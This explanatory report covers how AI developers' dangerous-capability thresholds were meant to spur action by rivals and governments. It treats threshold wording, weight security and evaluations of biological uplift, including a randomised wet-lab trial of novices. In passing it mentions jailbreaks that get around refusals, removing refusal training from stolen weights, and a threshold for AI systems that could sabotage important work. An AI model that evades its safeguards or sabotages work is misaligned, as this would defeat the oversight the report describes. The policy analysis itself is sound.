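# How dangerous-capability thresholds prompt action by other companies and governments

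## Capability thresholds and why they were expected to move others

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that an AI developer defines in advance, along with the stronger safeguards it will apply once a model reaches that level. These developers train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time; the best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their thresholds most often cover helping someone make a biological weapon, attacking computer systems, and automating AI research. A developer publishes its thresholds, tests and safeguards in a safety framework, a policy document such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

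A capability threshold sets in advance the point at which a company should take extra precautions. Some of the people who designed these policies hoped that thresholds would also lead others to act. A developer whose model had crossed one would have evidence of a new danger, which it could use to urge rival companies and governments to respond as well.

### A novice and a weapon

The standard example concerns biological weapons. Few people know how to make one, and very few of those would want to. A model that could advise as well as an expert would make that knowledge available to anyone who could use the model. Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise these policies, describes this case in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). He imagines a user with a college education, no relevant expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. A model crosses the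 threshold if its advice would give such a person a substantial chance (he suggests more than 10 per cent) of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

The developer attaches an if-then commitment to the threshold, a promise that if a model has ability X, then safeguards Y will be in place. Safeguards are measures against misuse of the model or theft of its weights, the learned numbers that encode what it can do. The weapons case requires both kinds. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding "jailbreaks", patterns of dialogue that get around the refusals, so the developer must ensure that even a determined person would reliably fail to extract the advice. Anyone with a copy of the weights can undo the refusal training, so the developer must also store them where a terrorist group would be very unlikely to reach them. A developer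 that cannot do both should not release or even keep the model until it can.

Much of the appeal of capability thresholds was that companies had to add safeguards only if a model reached a threshold. People who thought dangerous models were imminent could expect real safeguards soon, while people who thought them remote were agreeing to little beyond some testing.

Not every worrying capability is a good candidate for a threshold. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, looked for capabilities that had a substantial likelihood of causing more than $10 billion in damage, or a nontrivial likelihood of causing more than $100 billion, and that needed safeguards hard enough to require preparation. If a safeguard is quick and cheap, a developer can simply adopt it. Large-scale fraud is also a poor candidate, because banks would probably respond to the first incidents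 with better detection before the losses became enormous.

### What a test can prove

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model has a dangerous ability. Some are sets of exam questions, and others give the model a long task to carry out with software tools. The most demanding are uplift studies, in which researchers compare people who have the model with people who have only the tools they would use anyway, such as a search engine. Uplift is the difference in performance between the two groups.

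How much a dangerous-capability test proves depends heavily on whether the model scores high or low. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting such tests, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers to state which scores would "rule out" a dangerous ability, which would "rule in" one, and whether they fixed those scores before running the test. Their example is a multiple-choice test on troubleshooting laboratory experiments, on which science undergraduates score 60 per cent. A score below 60 is strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level troubleshooting skill, but a score above 60 is only minor evidence that it has the skill, so the developer must test further.

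The asymmetry arises because coaching a beginner through real laboratory work requires everything the quiz requires and much more. A model that fails the quiz will therefore fail as a coach, but a model that passes may fail as a coach too. So an easy test can provide rule-out evidence, which is strong enough to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, but not rule-in evidence, which is strong enough to show that a model has the ability and that the risk is real.

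A model's failure on a dangerous-capability test is reassuring only if the testers did their best to draw the ability out. The same model might do much better with better prompting, extra training or access to the web. *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that builds such tests, therefore treats most scores as lower bounds on ability. SecureBio adds that wrongly clearing a dangerous model is far worse than wrongly flagging a harmless one.

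Luca Righetti's *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* (2024) proposed looking for rule-in evidence by working backwards from a trial that sceptics would accept. A large group of non-experts would each get $50,000, a garage-style laboratory and perhaps three months to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Half would have an AI mentor and half only the internet. They would have to find the protocol, buy the equipment, get past suppliers' customer checks and learn the handiwork themselves. If the AI group did much better, Righetti thought, experts and officials might agree that companies should bear heavy costs to contain the risk. Righetti conceded that people would still argue about who counts as a non-expert, which virus to choose, and whether a success rate of 5 per cent would be frightening or only one of 50 per cent. One commenter added that if both groups succeeded,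 the result would be alarming but no reason to add safeguards to the model, since the model would have made no difference.

Uplift studies are slow and expensive. SecureBio estimates that developing a question set costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, and that a large enough uplift study costs millions. Developers therefore rely mostly on tests that can rule out a danger. Once models score well on these tests, nobody can show convincingly that the risk is low or that it is high. A cautious developer can still decide to add safeguards at its own expense, but a rival or government that would also have to take on a burden has reason to ask for stronger evidence.

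### Where the idea came from

The general scheme comes from METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, was then called ARC Evals and had been consulting with several parties on such policies. Under its plan, a developer would decide which observed abilities would make it unsafe to keep building more capable models, which protections it needed in the meantime, and how it would catch early warning signs. The developer would also state whether it was prepared to pause if its protections were inadequate for its models' abilities, and how outsiders could check that it kept its commitments. METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and saw them as practice for later standards, audits and regulation.

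Anthropic (2023) was the first major company to adopt such a policy. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, written with substantial advice from ARC Evals, took effect on 19 September 2023, a week before METR's post. Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. Level 1 covered systems that plainly posed no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. Level 2 covered the models of the day, including Claude 2. Level 3 would begin where a model substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or where it showed low-level autonomous abilities. Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release whenever its safeguards fell short of those required for a model's level. To avoid overshooting a level, it planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute (roughly,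 computing power adjusted for better training methods) and to set its tests to trigger early, with a sixfold margin.

OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind had published its Frontier Safety Framework by mid-2024. In May 2024, at a summit of governments and companies in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish such policies, and four more joined later. They also promised to set thresholds with input from trusted actors, including their home governments as appropriate, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. METR counted twelve published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025). Nine contain capability thresholds, and eight contain conditions for halting development. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also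 found that twelve companies had published or updated a framework during 2025, and that most risk management of this kind remained voluntary.

### How a threshold was supposed to reach beyond one company

When Anthropic published a third version of its policy in February 2026, it described four mechanisms by which it had hoped in 2023 to have an effect (Anthropic, 2026).

One pressure operated within Anthropic itself. If a safeguard is a condition of launching a model, everyone who wants the launch has a reason to get the safeguard built. Anthropic's chief executive described this pressure in *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (Amodei, 2023), where he advised other companies to let missed deadlines under the policy directly affect their ability to train models and ship products. He said Anthropic's security and testing teams had already had to expand their hiring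 greatly to have a reasonable chance of being ready for Level 3.

Anthropic also hoped that rivals would imitate it. It called this a "race to the top", in which companies compete to strengthen their safeguards, and expected the resulting policies to become industry standards or inform laws. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in the idea, Anthropic said it would like all frontier developers to adopt such policies.

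The third mechanism, consensus about risk, is the one by which a threshold influences outsiders. When a model reached an important threshold, such as the ability to support the production of a bioweapon from end to end, Anthropic would apply its own safeguards and then use what it had learned about the model to urge other companies and governments to require the same. Anthropic also recognised that no single company might be able to provide some later safeguards, such as protection against misuse by states. It hoped that by the time models were capable enough to need them, the danger would be clear to the world and governments would help.

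These mechanisms require very different levels of evidence. Pressure inside a company works as long as its leaders take the threshold seriously, and imitation can spread because a policy looks practical or because customers and officials expect one. Consensus requires test results that persuade people who did not write the threshold and may lose money by accepting it, and government coordination requires that those people already be persuaded.

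Anthropic's list is a recollection, and the documents from 2023 support some parts of it better than others. Amodei's speech mentions the internal pressure, the race to the top and the idea of company policies as a "prototype" for regulation, but not the plan to use a crossed threshold to argue that others should act. METR came closer to that plan when it wrote that, if others rushed ahead, a careful developer should press intensively for regulation and tell state authorities plainly that the danger was immediate.

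Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the original proposal and joined Anthropic full-time in 2025, gives a shorter list of goals in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). The policies were meant to make developers move urgently on safeguards, test practices that regulators could later require, and build consensus and common knowledge about risks. He says the first two goals never depended on ironclad promises, because a company would be embarrassed to miss its own standard and a safeguard already in wide use would be easier to write into law. He also denies that a substantial voluntary pause in AI development, without regulation behind it, was ever a core goal.

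That denial deserves some scrutiny, because Karnofsky led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy and has a stake in how people remember the original. Earlier writing partly supports him. In the 2024 Carnegie essay, he warned against expecting voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities. But in 2023 METR had told its readers to expect development to halt where sufficiently accurate tests found dangerous abilities, and Anthropic had explicitly promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to stop. Perhaps the fairest reading is that the pause was meant to make the company meet its deadline, since a company that would have to stop training without a safeguard will work hard to finish the safeguard and, if all goes well, will never have to stop.

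### Why one developer's safeguards may not be enough

When a developer's model crosses a threshold, the developer's safeguards may make the public little safer even if they hold, because a person who wants help with a weapon needs only one model that will give it. Karnofsky expected any given ability to become cheaper and easier to produce, which would bring in more companies and make it less likely that all of them kept to the same practices. If one of them publishes the weights of an equally capable model, users can remove its refusals. Meanwhile, the careful developer has spent money on filters and accepted delays. This is a collective action problem, because all developers would gain if they all held back, but each gains by not doing so.

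METR anticipated this difficulty from the start and suggested that developers include an escape clause. Anthropic's first policy compared a model's risk with that of search engines and textbooks but not rival companies' models, because Anthropic reasoned that another firm's dangerous model would not make its own acceptable. This keeps the standard from falling when rivals lower theirs, but a developer may have to maintain expensive safeguards even after attackers can get the same capabilities elsewhere.

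A company cannot provide some safeguards itself, even if every rival cooperates. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, defined five security levels, each matched to a class of attacker. The lowest stops amateurs. According to a speaker in *Security*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, the third is meant for cybercrime syndicates and insiders, and the fifth is for a company that a state's hackers have made their priority target. RAND interviewed 32 experts and identified 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing staff to reading the stray signals that computers emit. Stolen weights are valuable because the thief avoids the cost of training. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, whereas RAND estimated that running a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that models process.

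In passages that Anthropic quotes, RAND judged its fifth level "currently not possible" for a company to reach and thought reaching it "will likely require assistance from the national security community". Commercial use makes the problem harder because customers need online access to the model. According to SecurityWeek, RAND concluded that protecting internet-connected models against the most capable attackers "is currently not feasible". States can spread the cost of a hacking tool over many targets, and RAND notes that even US intelligence agencies have suffered severe breaches. In a later essay for the think tank IFP, RAND's researchers called for a national effort to reach the fifth level.

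Protecting a model's weights would still leave the know-how behind it exposed. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), RAND extended its scheme to the methods that make models better, some of which a researcher can reveal in a short conversation. Such leaks could help a rival build the same dangerous capability without stealing a model.

### From a threshold to a response

For a threshold to bring about action by anyone other than the developer that wrote it, a series of things has to happen, and weakness early on carries through to the end:

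1. The developer writes the threshold precisely enough for an outsider to check.
2. The developer and independent testers measure the ability, whether in biology, hacking or another field.
3. The developer decides whether its model has crossed the threshold, and applies the safeguards it promised.
4. It shows outsiders evidence strong enough to justify costs of their own.
5. Other companies match the safeguards, ignore them or take advantage of the gap.
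6. Governments issue warnings, ask for access and run their own tests, and may go on to restrict models or pass laws.
7. Developers and states agree on limits that bind them jointly.

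## Writing a threshold that outsiders can check

An outsider can check a threshold if two people who disagree about AI could look at the same evidence and agree on whether a model has crossed it. Whether they could agree depends on the threshold's wording and on what it measures. The main options are the computing power used to train the model, what the model can do, and how much harm it is likely to cause.

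### Compute, capability and risk

A compute threshold is the easiest kind to check because the developer knows roughly how many operations it used to train a model, and an auditor with access to its records could confirm the figure. But the figure is a poor guide to danger. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, notes that a compute threshold measures processing power whether or not the model can do anything dangerous in biology. Some laws still use compute thresholds, so OpenAI keeps one framework that depends on those legal thresholds, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and another that does not, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

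A risk threshold sets a limit on the probability and severity of harm, for example a one-in-a-million chance per year of an attack that kills a thousand people. This risk is what people care about, but outsiders can hardly check whether a model stays within the limit. They would have to estimate how many people want to carry out such an attack, how many would succeed without the model, and how often the safeguards would fail.

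Capability thresholds are a compromise between ease of checking and relevance to danger. An outsider with access to the model can test what it does without guessing how many terrorists there are, and the result is a better indicator of danger than a count of operations. The Frontier Model Forum says this is why capability thresholds have become the most common kind in biology. A few developers instead base thresholds on how much the model would help bring about a specific outcome, such as a small group carrying out a chemical attack. That ties the threshold to real harm, but realistic scenarios are hard to write and test. OpenAI's leaders suggested a newer candidate, perplexity, when they proposed shared limits in *People must remain in control of the future*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text.

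Experts surveyed in autumn 2024 generally agreed that outsiders should be able to verify a threshold and that governments should be able to enforce it. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a white paper published at Oxford, reports how strongly 166 experts agreed with each of 98 statements. The 379 people invited came mostly from an expert network run by the OECD. The experts also thought that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, because a company has a conflict of interest and may underestimate a risk, deliberately or not, to stay below the threshold. They disagreed about the role of training compute, though few would use it alone to decide that a model was unacceptably risky. The survey included a statement that thresholds should be quantitative, but the paper does not list this among the points of general agreement.

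Most of the experts also thought that a company should tell the public and key stakeholders when its model crosses a threshold, but they disagreed on what else it should do. Part of the difficulty is that people use "threshold" to mean different things. Schuett and colleagues defined a capability threshold by a model's abilities and its safeguards together, and used "red line" for an ability that would be unacceptable whatever the safeguards. A developer with excellent filters could release a model under the first definition but would have to stop under the second. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the survey never asked whether thresholds were a suitable tool, and so may have implied that they were. Some participants questioned their suitability unprompted.

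### What three developers have written

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version effective July 2026) and OpenAI's April 2025 framework describe overlapping dangers in different terms. OpenAI's framework has two levels. A model at the High level must have safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level must also have them during development.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
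| Biology (and chemistry) | Known weapons: the model significantly helps people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and use it. Novel weapons: it can stand in for scarce world-leading specialists, so that a well-funded team could design and deploy a new weapon. | High: the model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021. Critical: it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering process without human intervention. |
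| Hacking | No separate threshold. | High: the model automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws. Critical: it develops working attacks on unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or devises and executes new kinds of attack from a high-level goal. |
| AI research | The model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in pace, probably because of automation. | High: the model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: it is a superhuman research scientist, or progress runs at five times its 2024 speed for several months. |

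Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. According to the Frontier Model Forum, its biology threshold in May 2025 was a model that could significantly assist "a low-resourced actor with dual-use scientific protocols", substantially increasing that actor's ability to cause mass casualties. Google DeepMind (2025) made its definitions more precise that September. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels. According to the outside summary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these trigger assessment and safeguards when a risk is significant but not yet critical.

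Companies' thresholds are most alike in biology. The Frontier Model Forum compared the biology thresholds of six member companies and found that each was a slight variation on the same idea. A model crosses the threshold if it significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, make or use a biological weapon, compared with the other resources they have. The forum described this as an emerging consensus, but listed the meaning of "significantly" among the questions the companies had not settled. Some frameworks use "meaningful" or "material" instead, and in each case the developer must judge how much help meets the threshold.

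The companies also differ on what to compare the model with. Suppose testers find that novices do much better with a new model than with the tools of 2021, but no better than with other chatbots already on the market. The model may have crossed OpenAI's threshold as worded, but it has not crossed Amazon's, because Amazon compares its models with other publicly available research and tools. A fixed baseline year keeps the standard from slipping as rival models improve, though it may come to seem arbitrary as the world changes. In 2025 Anthropic used the online resources of 2023 as its baseline. Its current threshold for known weapons does not name a baseline.

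The Frontier Model Forum did not specify what evidence would show that a model had crossed the threshold. It advised developers to combine several kinds, such as whether the model can troubleshoot laboratory protocols or help someone acquire materials, because no single test is likely to be conclusive. It also thought the shared threshold should mainly prompt further assessment or safeguards, since someone with good advice still needs a laboratory. So the companies agree fairly well about whom they are worried about, but much less about how much help is too much, which is what a sceptical rival would dispute.

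OpenAI and Anthropic are further apart on hacking. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet its Critical hacking threshold. An Anthropic model with the same ability would cross no hacking threshold in Anthropic's policy, although Anthropic could still restrict it for other reasons. The US government has its own hacking benchmark, but it is classified, so outsiders cannot use it to compare the two companies. Even within OpenAI's framework, an outsider who knew how many systems Astra broke into would not know whether that number qualified as "many".

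Differences in how developers define their thresholds weaken any call for a common response. When one developer announces that its model has crossed a threshold and another stays silent, officials cannot easily tell whether the models differ or only the definitions do. The silent developer can truthfully say that its model has not reached its own threshold.

### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

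Anthropic has reworded its threshold for AI research several times, and each version requires a different observation to determine whether it has been met. The threshold concerns the danger that AI systems could speed up AI development so much that new abilities arrive faster than anyone can assess them.

In March 2025 Anthropic split an earlier threshold into two levels, one for fully automating entry-level AI research work and one for dramatically accelerating the growth of effective compute. The natural test of the entry-level threshold would be to give a model all of a junior researcher's work for some months and see whether anyone had to step in, but an outsider could not run that trial without access to the company's projects. The word "fully" also leaves room for argument, because a model that did nine-tenths of the job would not have reached the threshold even if the company had almost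 stopped hiring juniors. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level threshold, but said that confidently ruling it out was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

Two weeks later Anthropic published a new version of the policy, in which the threshold was whether AI could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018–2024, into one. Checking this requires measuring how fast models improved in those years and how fast they are improving now. Outsiders can do some of this by running published models on the same tests, so the new wording is easier for them to check than the old. But they could not measure the faster progress until it had happened, and they could not test models the company had not released.

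Readers soon noticed that doubling the rate of progress could mean either that models improve twice as fast or that each researcher gets twice as much done. In April Anthropic explained that it meant the first. This is probably the higher bar, since doubling research effort does not necessarily double progress.

The July 2026 version is longer and more exact. A model crosses the threshold if either of two conditions is met. The first is that the model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The second is that Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at both twice the rate it would otherwise expect and twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. The second condition also requires it to be plausible that automation is responsible for much of the doubling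 and that the trend would lead to still faster progress.

Anthropic illustrates the doubling with an example in which developers normally triple both the computing power they use and their efficiency in using it each year. Effective compute then grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9 a year. At double the rate of progress, two years of growth happen in one, so effective compute grows by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81 in a year, not 2 × 9 = 18.

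A numerical definition like this is much easier to argue about than "dramatic acceleration", but it is hard to determine what caused the growth. If progress doubles in a year when the company has also hired heavily and bought more chips, someone has to estimate how fast it would have gone without AI tools, which nobody can observe. Anthropic is far better placed than any outsider to make that estimate. The word "expect" also allows Anthropic to declare the threshold crossed before the acceleration appears in any data. This is useful as a warning, but others would have to trust the forecast.

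In July Anthropic also said that the threshold is not crossed if progress would have slowed to half its usual pace and AI tools bring it back to normal. AI has doubled the speed of research in this case, but Anthropic means the threshold to capture the start of runaway acceleration, and a steady pace might not lead to that. A developer could therefore owe half its progress to AI and remain below the threshold. Anthropic writes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

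The newer wording is more exact, but it also seems to set a higher bar, since replacing a whole research staff is harder than replacing its most junior member. The current policy has a separate threshold for AI systems that could sabotage important work, which covers part of what the entry-level threshold was for. Anthropic also says that it may make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds for research. But it replaced the old wording two weeks after conceding that the old threshold was getting hard to rule out. Outsiders may therefore suspect that Anthropic moved the threshold as its models approached it, and they cannot easily rule this out because Anthropic had not fixed in advance which results would count.

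If automation tripled the pace of progress, it would cross Anthropic's threshold but not necessarily OpenAI's Critical level, which requires a fivefold increase over 2024 or a superhuman research agent. OpenAI promises to halt development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic might therefore urge restraint on OpenAI before OpenAI's own policy called for it.

### What exact wording costs

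Vague wording is common across the industry. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies in December 2025 against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They quoted the relevant text and explained their reasoning for each of the 780 scores, one for each company on each criterion. The totals ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent.

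No company scored 25 per cent or more for defining its risk tolerance, the greatest risk it is willing to accept. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Stelling and colleagues argue that a developer should derive its if-then commitments from its tolerance, so that the risk left after safeguards stays within it. If the company never states a tolerance, outsiders cannot tell whether it has set the threshold in the right place. They are also less able to notice when it lowers its standards, and the researchers found commitments that had weakened over time without clear justification.

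These scores measure companies' written commitments, which may be better or worse than their practice, and they depend on the scorers' judgement. They also predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite. But written commitments increasingly matter in law. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues point out that it is unclear what counts as a violation. Such fines give developers a reason to avoid promises whose violation would be easy to prove.

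Developers also have legitimate reasons to avoid precise thresholds. If a threshold is a score on a particular test, a developer can tune its model to score just below it. Exact thresholds also go out of date. A year after its first policy, Anthropic decided that low-level autonomous abilities did not justify Level 3 safeguards, and made them a prompt for further testing instead. It also dropped its sixfold safety margin because the science of testing was too immature to support such a precise figure. It stopped fixing its tests in advance because it thought they might miss new dangers or cause alarm too early. From then on, its staff had to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold.

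Vaguer policies have needed frequent revision too. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, and Google DeepMind published four between May 2024 and April 2026. In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its framework after Astra came close to the Critical hacking threshold (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Frequent revision is reasonable in a field that changes this fast, but it means an outsider must check which version applied when a developer made its decision.

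Anthropic defends its flexible wording by saying that nobody can yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a threshold has been passed. It accepts that, as a result, one party's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's. To address this, it would prefer third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether the arguments are good enough.

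The scores of Stelling and colleagues lend this defence some support. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 75 per cent on governance, where AI companies can borrow from older industries, but only 39 per cent on analysing and evaluating risk. The researchers suggest that methods for analysing and evaluating risk may still have to be developed. The aviation industry learned much of what it knows from accidents, whereas AI developers are trying to set limits for disasters that have not happened.

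A developer that cannot define "significant" once and for all can still publish, before it tests a model, the results that would lead it to conclude that the model had crossed the threshold. It can date that list and explain any changes. The median company scored 17 per cent on analysing and evaluating risk, less than half of what it could have reached by copying its peers, so companies could make their thresholds considerably easier to check without waiting for better science.

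## Testing for help with biological weapons, where results stay ambiguous

Nobody can test directly whether a model would help a novice make a biological weapon, because that would mean asking novices to make one. Testers instead use substitutes, which range from exam questions, the cheapest option, to hands-on work with harmless materials in a real laboratory, which most closely resembles the actual threat.

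### Tests on paper and on screen

Exam questions are the quickest test, because a developer can reuse the same set on every new model. They were most useful while models did worse than experts. By early 2025, according to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. In September 2026 Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, on which experts had averaged 0.22. These figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the account of a model's tests that a developer publishes at release. The model also scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two longer virology tasks, where Anthropic treats anything above 0.80 as notable. Scores this high no longer rule out that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, though question sets have never been able to prove that it could.

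In expert red-teaming, specialists try to develop a weapons scenario with the model's help and then rate how much it contributed. Anthropic's scale runs from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks and a simple search, to 4, for rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists who tested Mythos 5.1 gave it a median score of 2, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. With so few raters, one person's rating can change the overall result.

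Red-teaming is more informative about the higher threshold, at which a model could substitute for scarce world-leading specialists. No expert has yet rated an Anthropic model that highly, and Anthropic relies partly on this to conclude that Mythos 5.1 is below the threshold. Red-teaming is less informative about what novices could do. The testers found that the model proposed overoptimistic plans and presented guesses as figures. People who knew how to challenge the model caught more of these errors, while others built on them.

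Planning trials add a comparison group. Some participants write a plan with the model and others write one with only the internet, and experts grade the results. In a 2024 OpenAI trial with 50 biology experts and 50 students, those who had a research version of GPT-4 scored slightly higher, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. RAND found little difference in a similar exercise, but its participants used public models that refused some requests, and those refusals may partly explain the result.

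Anthropic reported in March 2025 that novices wrote somewhat better plans with its model, though even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. This result helps rule out serious risk, but only for the model tested. By May a stronger model was ready, and Anthropic applied its Level 3 safeguards. The company had not found that the risk was high, but Karnofsky explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it felt it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low.

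Later planning trials have shown larger effects. Anthropic reported one in 2026 involving 33 biologists with PhD-level training. Those with a model averaged 0.64 out of 1 and those without averaged 0.37, too large a gap to attribute to chance, but the graders did not consider any plan fully viable. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found an even larger gain among novices, who worked on eight sets of computer-based biology problems with or without large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. Participants with models were about four times as accurate as those without, and beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. However, they did worse than the models did alone, so they did not get the models' full benefit.

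If every plan produced in a planning trial is unworkable, that is good evidence that the model tested is not yet dangerous. But once some plans look workable, the trial cannot show whether the people who wrote them could carry them out.

### The laboratory trial

In February 2026 Karnofsky wrote that a well-resourced randomised trial was complete and its results were forthcoming. He did not name it, but it was almost certainly the one that Active Site, a research nonprofit, published that month. The Frontier Model Forum, to which Anthropic belongs, helped fund the trial. Luca Righetti, who had called for harder tests of this kind in 2024, was a co-author.

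*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial of 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' misuse filters off. The other 76 had the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They were given goals but had to work out the methods and materials themselves. The scientists who assessed their samples did not know which group each came from.

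The trial had five tasks, three of which represented the core steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless and could not reproduce on its own. The researchers decided beforehand that the main result would be the share of people who completed all three. The percentages below come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain-language account of the trial.

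| Task | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring out small volumes (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

Only four people with models completed the core tasks, compared with five without. The models did seem to help along the way. People who had them grew cells successfully about six days sooner, and a larger share of them reached almost every intermediate step that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical analysis and estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that models made success less likely, to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people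 had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the result they had planned to report.

The outcome surprised people who follow the subject. Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 30 forecasters with strong records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict it for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*. On average, they expected 27 per cent of the model group and 12 per cent of the internet group to complete the core tasks. According to METR, several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat after seeing the results. So when Anthropic might have been urging others to act, the most rigorous evidence available had made some people slightly less concerned.

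### What 75 people per group can reveal

The trial was too small to detect a modest effect, even one that would matter. Suppose that 5 per cent of novices succeed without a model and 10 per cent succeed with one. If many people were trying to build a weapon, the model would double the number who managed it. Researchers can estimate how many people they need in each group to detect such a difference:

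people per group ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with the model. The figure 7.85 follows from the common conventions that a trial should have only a 5 per cent chance of reporting a difference if there is none, and an 80 per cent chance (its "power") of detecting a real difference. For a rise from 5 to 10 per cent, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.09) ÷ 0.0025, or about 430 people per group.

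If the model doubled the success rate from 5 to 10 per cent, researchers with 75 per group would expect about four successes without it and seven or eight with it. Luck often produces a gap of that size, so the trial would have only about a one-in-five chance of detecting the improvement. The success rate would have to rise to about 20 per cent for the trial to detect the change reliably. Karnofsky's suggested threshold for the novice was a 10 per cent chance of success, so a trial of this size could easily miss a model crossing it.

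The researchers had assumed that about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the model group would complete the core tasks, a difference that 75 people per group would have been enough to detect. But the tasks proved much harder than their pilot work had suggested. Few people succeeded, and two more successes in the model group would have put it ahead. At the success rate they saw, the researchers calculated that the trial had a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

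The ratio between the two groups' success rates has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial is consistent with models cutting success by three-quarters or more than doubling it. The result is therefore good evidence against a very large effect but little evidence about a moderate one.

### Why the model group did no better

The trial could have missed an effect because of its sample size, but the models may also have had little effect. Laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice and by watching others. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people with access to models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without access became more convinced that models would have helped. If practical skill is the main obstacle, models could improve on exams for years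 without making novices much more dangerous.

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that this is no reason for comfort, because the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives them some support. More than half of the internet group taught themselves to grow human cells, which the researchers had expected to depend heavily on hands-on teaching. But few people in either group managed the other two core tasks.

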